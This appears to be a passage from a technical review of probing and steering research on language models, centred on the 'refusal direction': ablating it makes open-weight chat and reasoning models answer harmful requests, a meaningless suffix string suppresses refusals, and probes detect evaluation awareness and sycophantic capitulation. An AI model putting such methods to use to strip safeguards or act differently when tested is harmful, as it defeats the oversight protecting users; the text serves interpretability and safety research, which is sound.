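Even when the tasks are identical, the wording around them can determine which direction a probe finds. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. He wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting real use, put them around the same task text, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the 36 combinations. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different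 wordings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

More tasks would therefore not have brought the directions closer together. The wording even affected a conclusion about model size. When Noël changed only the wording for real use, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size across four Qwen2.5 models ranged from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Part of each direction was common to all wordings (27% of the variance among directions), so the concept may have left some trace. Noël recommends using many wordings and reporting the score for each.

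He also scored a direction built to contain no information about evaluation, and it recovered much of each published score. This is possible because the test set's "testing" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its "deployment" examples are real user requests.

*CG-Probes* (2026) describes a probe that performed better. The probe grades patients' medical queries on several properties and was tested on pairs of queries about the same topic. For two of the properties, changing the grade moved the projection 3.7 and 6.2 times as much as paraphrasing the query did, and 94–99% of the moves were in the expected direction. Matched requests like Winninger's, each with a paraphrase for comparison, would allow the same test of a refusal direction.

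### Chance fits in thousands of dimensions

With 4,096 entries per activation and 256 prompts, a linear probe can almost always reproduce any labelling of the prompts perfectly, even one made by coin tosses. The mean difference has a similar problem, although it has no fitted weights beyond its two averages. Suppose the activations are noise, each with 4,096 independent entries of variance 1, and we randomly label 128 activations "heads" and the other 128 "tails". Their projections on their own mean-difference direction cluster around +4 and −4, with a spread of about 1. The two groups look separated because each activation contributed to one of the averages that define the direction. New noise activations, which did not contribute, project around 0 whatever their label.

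The effect is smaller in real activations because their entries are correlated, but a plot of projections is evidence for a direction only if the projections come from new prompts rather than the ones used to find the direction.

Testing a probe on new data doesn't reveal memorisation if what the probe memorised recurs in that data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model older than the transformers discussed here. The same words occur in the training and test sentences, so a probe could learn a list of words and their usual tags. To measure how well probes can memorise such a list, they assigned each word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored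 97.3% and 92.8%.

They call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, so the other probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting that probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its real score but lowered its random score to 80.6%. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

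Success on the control task may not come from the probe alone, because an activation that identifies a word contains the information needed to look up that word's random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection to the control after its own probe scored 74% on random tags. That score would have made the probe the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way.

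A control task also has to preserve any suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

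Researchers commonly shuffle the labels across all prompts and refit the probe, but this tests only whether the probe's accuracy could be due to chance. In the *CG-Probes* experiments, the refitted probes fell to chance level, as expected. A probe that detects only topic would pass the same test, because shuffling breaks the label's link to topic as well as its link to harm. Researchers need matched prompts to rule out the possibility that a probe detects only topic.

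### Information that no later layer reads

Layers only add to the residual stream, so an activation can contain information left over from earlier layers' computations, and a probe can read it even if later layers don't use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed erasing a property and checking whether the model can still perform its task. They used iterative nullspace projection to erase properties from BERT's final activations, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

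A linear probe identified where phrases begin with 85% accuracy and where they end with 83%, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common label. Erasing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2% for beginnings and 94.3% for ends. A probe for coarse part-of-speech tags scored 92%, but erasing those tags cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure.

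A claim that a model does not use a direction has to specify the task and the place in the network. The 94% figure is for words that are visible in BERT's input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than deleting random directions did. They also suspect that layers before the final one use the boundaries.

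Belrose and co-authors repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, deleting 17 directions instead of hundreds. Erasure did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11, although part-of-speech probes work best at earlier layers. A researcher who chooses the layer with the best probe score can therefore miss the layers where the information matters most. The older method had shown its largest effect at layer 6, but it deleted so many directions that the effect is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information in particular.

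### Three capitulation directions

Chat models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind this behavior in eight Qwen and Llama models of up to 14 billion parameters. They asked factual questions and followed each correct answer with four kinds of objection, such as simple doubt or an appeal to an expert. They counted a change from a correct answer to a wrong one as a "flip". For questions that produced both flips and held answers, they computed a difference-in-means direction, which is the difference between the average activations just before each outcome.

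They tested each question on a direction computed from the other questions. Before collecting data, they had decided that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70, and that this AUROC had to exceed the average with shuffled labels by two standard deviations. They then ablated three of the directions and counted flips on new questions.

| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
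|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions scored above their shuffled-label thresholds (0.580 for the smallest model). A researcher who looked only at statistical significance would have reported three capitulation directions, but only one had a detectable effect on behaviour. Even with that one, about three-quarters of the flips remained.

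Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters, but they decline to generalise a threshold from three models. They are right to be cautious, because the interval for the smallest model includes −4.8, so its direction could have had as large an effect as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. The three models also differ in size and family, and either difference could explain the pattern. Comparing strong and weak directions within one model would be a cleaner test.

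The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objections. Each question was paired with each kind of objection only once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection. In Qwen2.5 7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer separated flips from holds better than their shuffled-label thresholds, although heads that early cannot represent a coming decision to give in. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction within each kind of objection. These directions' cosines in that model were all positive, from 0.10 to 0.50, so the main direction probably doesn't just detect objection types.

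The same study shows how searching many attention heads for the best one inflates the score. The best of 336 heads in the smallest Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.742. With shuffled labels, the best head scored at least as high about one time in 20.

### Correct answers or likely ones?

A direction can affect behaviour and still be mislabelled. In an early example, Marks and Tegmark's vector derived from likely and unlikely text moved a model's truth judgements almost as much as a truth vector did. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, make a general claim of this kind about directions for correctness, safety and bias in question answering. They call all the continuations that lead to the same answer its basin, and their total probability the basin's mass. If a model gives "Paris" in 70% of its replies, however it words them, that basin has a mass of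 0.7. They hypothesise that these directions track mass, and that they appear to track correctness because the likelier answer is usually the correct one.

Yu and colleagues trained correctness probes on two selections of answer pairs to separate correctness from likelihood. The correct answer was the likelier one in the first selection and the less likely one in the second, but the labels marked it as positive in both. They then had each probe choose answers to the same new questions, and compared it with a baseline that ranks answers by the average log-probability of their tokens. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on the first selection beat the baseline and probes trained on the second did worse than it.

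Another set of probes was trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which of the two the model gave a higher probability. On a set of school science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5 7B still picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline.

Steering gave a similar result in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Yu and colleagues averaged the differences between correct and wrong answers into one vector and added it to the activations. Whichever answer had started out more likely gained more log-probability than the other, even when that answer was wrong.

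These results are strong evidence against calling such a vector a correctness direction without further tests, but they leave open what it represents. When a model gives more probability to a wrong answer, its estimate of what is correct may be wrong, and a direction representing that estimate would reverse in the same cases. The experiments also used base models and mostly fixed lists of answers, so they do not show that a refusal direction in a chat model tracks only the probability of a refusal.

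### What a probe can establish

If a probe works on new prompts and matched pairs, and beats a text-only classifier, then the property can be read along that direction for the model, layer and kind of prompt tested. This is worth knowing even if the model never uses the direction.

A failed probe is informative when the same procedure succeeds on something known to be present. Aamir and Bin Adil could tell from the activations whether a conversation contained an objection, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models, so a broken procedure probably doesn't explain the weak capitulation directions in the smaller models. Too little data could still explain a weak direction, as the smallest Qwen model had only 17 usable questions. A linear probe can also fail because the property is represented nonlinearly, in a form that later layers could still use.

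Monitoring requires even less, since a probe only has to flag the right prompts. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from them. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the mean-difference direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' thresholds transferred less well to new data. Thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second dataset.

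## What is the evidence that one direction controls refusal?

A model may not use a direction that a probe finds, so the main evidence for a refusal direction comes from changing activations along it. Arditi and colleagues did this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing a single direction from a model's activations made it answer harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. The result has since held in newer chat models and in other languages. It is less clear in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and it does not hold for every kind of refusal.

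### Necessary and sufficient

Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. A lamp's fuse is necessary, because the lamp goes out without it, but not sufficient, because fitting a fuse doesn't switch the lamp on. If either of two switches can light the lamp, each is sufficient but not necessary.

Ablating the direction tests whether refusal depends on it. If the model had another way to produce refusals, it would keep refusing. Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal. If a direction only helped the model understand requests, ablating it might end refusals because the model could no longer recognise harmful requests. But adding it to the activations while the model processed a request for a cake recipe would not cause a refusal.

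Arditi and colleagues ran their main test on prompts they had not used to find or choose the directions. These were 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection that covers ten categories such as fraud and malware, and 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

Replies to harmful prompts received two scores. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain any of 12 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, labels as safe. The two measures can give different results for the same reply. After ablation, one model answered a request for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another model opened with a stock refusal and then gave the harmful information.

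In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the refusal score from 95% to 1% and the safety score from 97% to 15%. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each figure is at most about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the change. The gap between 1% and 15% means that at least 14 replies contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful, which a count of refusal phrases alone would not have shown. The other 12 models also refused nearly all the harmful requests before ablation, and ablation made them refuse less and give unsafe answers. Anyone who has a model's weights can ablate the direction, so this is a weakness of open-weight models.

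Adding the vector made the models refuse everyday requests that they would normally answer. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous, and it called a list of verbs illegal and unethical. Such replies may mean that the vector represents harm rather than refusal itself.

An ablation could in principle stop refusals by blocking the words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues checked this by asking the ablated Llama-3 8B to repeat a typical refusal sentence, which it did. When they asked it which of five requests it should reject, it picked the same three harmful ones as the original model, although its explanations were muddled. These are single examples, but they suggest that the model kept the vocabulary of refusal and some knowledge of what it was supposed to refuse.

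Activations along the direction also change with refusal when nobody edits them. Some meaningless strings of text stop a model from refusing when they appear after a request. Arditi and colleagues tested one such string on Qwen 1.8B, using 128 requests that the model normally refused, and compared it with random strings of the same length. With no string or a random one, the activations at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the effective string, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. This test covers one model and one string, but it usefully supplements the main experiments, because the edited activations there may be unlike any the model produces by itself.

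### What else the removal changes

A model that had lost its general abilities might also stop refusing, so Arditi and colleagues tested the ablated models on general knowledge, science, common sense and school mathematics. Scores fell by less than one percentage point on average, and most of the differences were within noise. Qwen 7B was the main exception, as its mathematics score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

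Results differed on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 (Llama-2 70B) to 5.9 points (Yi 6B). Arditi and colleagues note that many questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse. When they asked Llama-3 8B why the government lies about alien ships, the original model disputed the premise. The ablated model said there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons for a cover-up. Rejecting a false premise is a little like refusing a request, so the lower scores may be another effect of losing refusal. They could also mean that removing the direction affects honesty, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

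The side effects depend on how one suppresses refusal. Subtracting the difference-in-means vector from every token's activation, at the one layer it came from, reduced refusals about as much as ablation did. In Llama-3 8B, it gave a refusal score of 1% and a safety score of 16%. But subtraction made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Arditi and colleagues measured this with the model's loss on its own replies to harmless instructions, where a lower loss means better prediction. The loss was 0.195 originally, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction, and subtraction was worse than ablation in all 13 models. Subtraction moves an average harmful activation to the harmless average, but it also moves harmless activations by the same amount, which takes them far beyond their usual range. Testing only subtraction would therefore have made refusal seem much more entangled with the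 model's other behavior.

Arditi and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to larger or proprietary models. They also regard all their measures of coherence as flawed and do not know what the directions mean. The term "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, but the vector might represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name.

### Refusal on instruction

A result in the same paper limits the claim that refusal needs the direction. Developers often place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message. Llama-2's default prompt contains instructions to answer safely, without harmful or unethical content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues ran ablated models on 159 harmful requests from another collection, HarmBench, with and without these default prompts, and measured how often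 the models gave a harmful answer.

| Ablated model | No system prompt | Default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% |

Ablation removes the direction at every layer and token, so whatever kept the Llama-2 models from answering must have been represented in other directions. The wording of the system prompt explains only part of this, because Qwen 7B still gave harmful answers to 75.5% of the requests with Llama-2's prompt. Arditi and colleagues suspect that Llama-2 models respond more strongly to system prompts in general.

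Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied the effect of instructions more directly, in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They tried to control refusal by adding or removing one, two, three or five directions, and counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent and showed the intended behaviour. For harmful requests, one direction was enough and further directions added little, even when the prompt included an instruction to refuse such requests. The large effect of Llama-2's system prompt may therefore be specific to that model family.

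The same directions could not control refusal in a model instructed to refuse every request, including one to explain nuclear fusion. Wang and colleagues then computed new directions for this kind of refusal by contrasting a refusal with a compliant reply to the same harmless question. Even five of these directions did not control the refusals reliably, and removing three or more in the Qwen model began to make its replies incoherent.

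Part of the failure may come from the method, since they removed directions only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could write them back. But removal with the same restriction still worked on harmful requests. It is also unclear whether refusing on orders is the same behaviour as refusing harmful requests. A model told to decline everything is following an instruction, and stopping it may require interfering with instruction-following in general. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that 11 kinds of refusal have different directions but share a substantial common component.

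### One direction in 14 languages

The original experiments were in English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated the prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Japanese, Thai and Yoruba, and tested each language on 572 harmful requests. A classifier judged the replies after translation back into English.

When Wang and colleagues ablated the direction computed from English prompts, harmful answers rose sharply in every language they tested, in models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For three of the models, they also computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts, and ablating any of these brought the rate of harmful answers close to 90% or above across the other languages. Models refused less consistently outside English even without ablation. Llama-3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful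 requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

Adding the English refusal vector to Gemma-2 9B also worked across languages, cutting harmful answers to 0% in most of them. This is weaker evidence that the direction alone can cause refusal than the original test, in which Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests. Here the vector only had to strengthen refusals of harmful ones.

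Yoruba is the partial exception. In Gemma-2 9B, the English vector reduced harmful answers in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, a much smaller effect than in other languages. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction transfers only between languages in which the model has learned to refuse. The ablation results for Yoruba fit this conclusion less well, because removing the English direction from the same model raised harmful answers from 57% to 87%. The refusals that did occur in Yoruba therefore seem to have depended on that direction.

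The directions for different languages had high cosine similarities, which would explain the transfer. Some of that similarity may come from the data, because all the prompts are translations of the same English sets, and any difference in topic or phrasing between the harmful and harmless prompts probably survives translation. But a vector that represented only phrasing would be unlikely to stop a model from refusing in Thai.

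Models refuse less reliably in some languages, even if the refusal direction is shared across them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because harmful and harmless prompts are less well separated outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. For Llama-3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in the other four languages they examined. Among those four, however, the model gave the fewest harmful answers in German, which had the lowest separation, and the most in Yoruba, which had the highest. Their explanation predicts the opposite. A more direct test supports it better. They took the difference between the average activations of harmful prompts that the model answered and of those that it refused. When they shifted the answered prompts by this difference, towards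 the refused ones, the model refused nearly all of them.

### Models that reason before they answer

A chat model has to start refusing or complying within its first few words. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a long passage in which it works through the request, before it replies. It generates each word based on the text so far, so whether it refuses can depend on what it has already written.

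Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured this dependence in four open models. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, each model wrote five chains of thought and five replies to each chain. A second model scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full and specific answer. If a model always refuses after one chain and always complies after another, its scores will vary a lot across all the replies to that prompt, but not among replies that follow the same chain.

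In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1, the average standard deviation was 0.212 for a given prompt and 0.108 for a given chain. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which refused far more often, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined the outcome. The first sentence of a chain could be decisive. For one prompt, the DeepSeek model's average score was 0.98 after one opening sentence and 0.00 after another with almost the same meaning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome usually developed more gradually.

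Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for refusal directions by contrasting prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered. They computed one direction from activations at the end of the prompt and another from activations in the chain of thought. The two directions were not very similar, but ablating either one greatly reduced refusals on 487 new prompts. In GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 3.5% with the chain-of-thought direction ablated, and to 7.0% with the end-of-prompt direction ablated.

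The effect was less consistent on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused. Average scores after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. With the end-of-prompt direction, about 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs on these prompts never reached a reply, and some got stuck in loops. Ablation also hurt performance more than it had in chat models, typically lowering scores on difficult reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. Those tests require long chains of thought, in which small errors can build up, so the drops are not quite comparable to those on the chat models' benchmarks.

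Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect on activations from the effect of the written text. They tested only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They subtracted a multiple of the difference-in-means vector at one layer instead of ablating a direction. They took this vector from the end of the instruction or, in one condition, from the end of the chain of thought.

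| Vector subtracted while the model replies | Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| End of instruction | Original | 39% |
| End of chain of thought | Original | 43% |
| End of instruction | None | 70% |
| End of instruction | Rewritten with the vector subtracted | 94% |
| None | Rewritten earlier with the vector subtracted | 48% |

The 39% applies only when the model had to keep the chain of thought it had written before steering. That text often contains ethical reasons for refusing, and it stays in the model's context while the model writes the reply. The closest equivalent in a chat model would be to start steering halfway through a refusal. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, the models wrote everything under the intervention, so the figure to compare with theirs is 94%.

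In the last row, a chain of thought written under steering reversed 48% of refusals even though Yang and colleagues no longer changed the activations, so the text alone produces part of the effect. They interpret the 70% as evidence that the original chain counteracts steering. But they report no unsteered run without a chain of thought, so some of the 70% could come from removing the model's reasoning.

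For the same DeepSeek model, Yamaguchi and colleagues obtained an average score of only 0.29 with their end-of-prompt direction. The two studies used different prompts to compute the direction, different interventions and different ways of judging replies, so much of the apparent unreliability of refusal directions in reasoning models may come from the choice of method. Yang and colleagues compared two automatic ways of judging replies with human labels on 50 replies. A search for stock phrases, which had worked for chat models in 2024, recognised only 36% of the refusals, while a version of Llama Guard recognised 84%.

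### How an added vector produces a refusal

These experiments show that changing one direction changes the reply, but they don't show the steps in between. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced those steps in three small models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B with its reasoning mode switched off. They added the vector to make the models refuse harmless requests and subtracted it to make them answer harmful ones.

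They first estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the change in the reply. Then they kept the most important connections and reset the others to the values they have without steering. Keeping between 8% and 11% of the connections from the steered layer onwards recovered 85% of the effect on the model's choice of tokens. Keeping only the others recovered almost none of it.

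An attention head computes attention scores, which determine how much it reads from each earlier token, and copies a transformed version of what it reads into the current token's stream. Cheng and colleagues tested these two functions separately. For each new token, they ran the model without the vector and saved the attention scores, then ran it again with the vector, using the saved scores. The heads could then respond to the vector only through what they copied. In a second experiment, they froze what the heads copied and let the attention scores change.

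| Frozen at unsteered values | Harmless requests answered (Gemma, Llama, Qwen) | Harmful requests answered (Gemma, Llama, Qwen) | Average loss of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0%, 3%, 2% | 80%, 85%, 83% | – |
| Attention scores | 3%, 14%, 7% | 74%, 70%, 70% | 8.83 points |
| What heads copy | 57%, 99%, 49% | 6%, 25%, 33% | 64 points |

Steering works best when the harmless column is low and the harmful column is high. Freezing the attention scores weakened steering only a little. Cheng and colleagues report the loss as 8.83%, which is the average change in percentage points over the three models and both tests. Freezing what the heads copy removed most of steering's effect, and in Llama it almost completely stopped the vector from causing refusals.

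Some simple algebra helps to explain the difference. Let $a_j$ be the share of attention that a head gives to token $j$, $x_j$ that token's activation, $W$ the matrix that transforms what the head copies, and $s$ the steering vector. The shares add up to 1, so, apart from a rescaling step, the output of the head is:

$$\sum_j a_j W(x_j + s) = \sum_j a_j W x_j + W s$$

The head contributes $Ws$ wherever it attends, because the vector is present at every token. Removing only this term caused a drop of 47 points, which is most of the 64. The MLP layers also respond to the vector directly, and blocking that response caused a drop of about 45 points, but Cheng and colleagues did not study in detail what those layers do with the vector.

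The algebra also suggests that attention scores may matter little here because the experimenters add the same vector at every token. They may matter more in an unedited model, where the information that a request is harmful starts at particular tokens and heads must attend to those tokens to pick it up. When Arditi and colleagues examined the meaningless string that stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing, they found that the heads that normally write most strongly along the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The circuit that Cheng and colleagues found begins at the layer where they add the vector, so it describes how a model responds to the refusal direction but not what activates that direction.

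It is sometimes easy to interpret what the heads copy. Cheng and colleagues identified the vocabulary tokens that the term $Ws$ favours for individual heads. For one head in Gemma, these included "prohibition" and "forbidding". For other heads, the words were related to harm, so this method does not reveal whether the vector represents prohibition or harm.

They also trained two more steering vectors for Gemma and Llama by gradient descent. These pointed in rather different directions from the difference-in-means vector and from each other, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the important connections for any two vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, and the circuit for one vector worked for the others. A random circuit twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. Different vectors can apparently act through largely the same circuit, at least when added at the same layer.

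Cheng and colleagues set between 85% and 96% of each vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, and the vectors kept most of their effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, they kept only nine of the difference-in-means vector's 3,072 entries, and its success on a new set of harmful requests fell by only about 5%. This would be surprising if no individual entry of the residual stream were special, and it suggests that the later layers of that model rely on a few entries much more than on the rest.

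## What must an intervention show before the direction counts as real?

Changing activations along a direction can change a model's replies even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. A large enough push in almost any direction disrupts later layers, and a disrupted model may stop refusing only because it no longer does most things properly. A vector may also have a more general effect than its name suggests, such as making the model sound cautious. And an edit can send information along a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Each possibility requires a different control, and some steering vectors that passed the easier controls have failed the harder ones.

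### How an edit can open an idle route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, the kind of swap that Marks and Tegmark used on true and false statements. A researcher copies an activation from a run on prompt A into a run on prompt B and checks whether the output changes to the one for A. To test a single direction, the researcher transfers only the projection on a unit vector $v$:

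$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output always equals $x$, which comes from the third entry. The first entry also contains $x$ but doesn't affect the output. The second entry would affect the output if it weren't always 0.

Patching along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. Patching the third entry would have given the same output, but this edit leaves the third entry unchanged. It uses the difference between the inputs in the first entry to change the second, which plays no role in the unedited network.

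Directional ablation has the same weakness. Removing this direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0. Every other input also gives 0 after the ablation. By the standards of the refusal experiments, the direction would look both necessary and sufficient.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences like "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the keys to", where the right next word is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, that later heads use this signal, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. When Makelov and colleagues replaced that MLP's whole activation with one from a sentence with the names swapped, the gap between the two names' logits grew by 8% rather than shrinking.

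Gradient descent nevertheless found a direction in the MLP's hidden activations that shrank the gap by 46.7%. The MLP has 3,072 hidden entries, and its output matrix can pass on at most 768 independent combinations of them, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions reduced the effect to 13.5%. An effective direction existed even after Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices.

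A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 behaved differently. Patching it reduced the gap by 140.7%, so the model now preferred the wrong name on average. Patching still reduced the gap by 127.5% after removal of the part of the direction that the three most important later heads don't read. Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the output of earlier layers can't bypass an edit made there. Refusal directions are also in the residual stream, which makes this problem less likely for them but doesn't rule it out.

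### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in dimensions that don't affect later layers, so a valid direction may include some of them.

They applied the same test to the toy network's third entry, (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is the right direction. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the right direction fails the test. If the part is first scaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is the full 5. But the part of the illusory direction that affects the output points the same way and also gives 5, so the test does not distinguish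 the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial in the toy example, since rotating its three entries makes the illusory direction the faithful one. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the GPT-2 experiments. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because the direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each halved the gap would together reverse the answer. A further experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is easier to criticise because it fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return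 one memorised answer. That objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which tested its direction on new names and sentence templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, patching changed the answer in about 4% of cases in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Both sides accept these measurements but disagree about whether the MLP direction reveals anything about the unedited model. An effect on the output is not enough to show that it does, because the unedited activations must also vary along the part of the direction that affects later layers. In the MLP, they barely did.

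### Random vectors of equal length

The simplest control replaces the learned vector with a random one of the same length. If the random vector works equally well, the effect comes from the size of the change to the activations.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran this control and two others on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study covered seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Raj built difference-in-means steering vectors from separate questions, then steered towards and away from each behaviour, choosing the strength that changed the answers most without lowering scores on three capability tests by more than a set limit. This gave 109 settings.

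On new questions, the learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), for example from 0.5 to about 0.62. Raj compared each setting with 20 control vectors of each kind.

| Control vector | Average gain in each model | Settings where the learned vector exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
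| Shuffled labels | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, equal disruption | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |

A random vector is a weak baseline because it is almost perpendicular to the learned vector. Outperforming it shows only that the learned vector works better than directions unrelated to it.

### Shuffled labels

A stricter control keeps the examples and the method but randomizes the labels. For each pair of examples, the researcher randomly chooses which activation to subtract from the other, then averages the differences as usual. If the resulting vector works as well as the learned one, the effect comes from the kind of text in the examples or from the averaging, not from the labels.

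In Raj's experiments, shuffled vectors had an average effect close to zero, yet the learned vector clearly beat them in only 79 of 109 settings. An extreme case shows how both can be true. Suppose the difference in every pair is (2, 0, 1). Any shuffled average is a positive or negative multiple of (2, 0, 1), so scaling it to the original length gives either the learned vector or its reverse. Half of the shuffled vectors would have the same effect as the learned vector and half would have the opposite effect, so their average effect would be zero.

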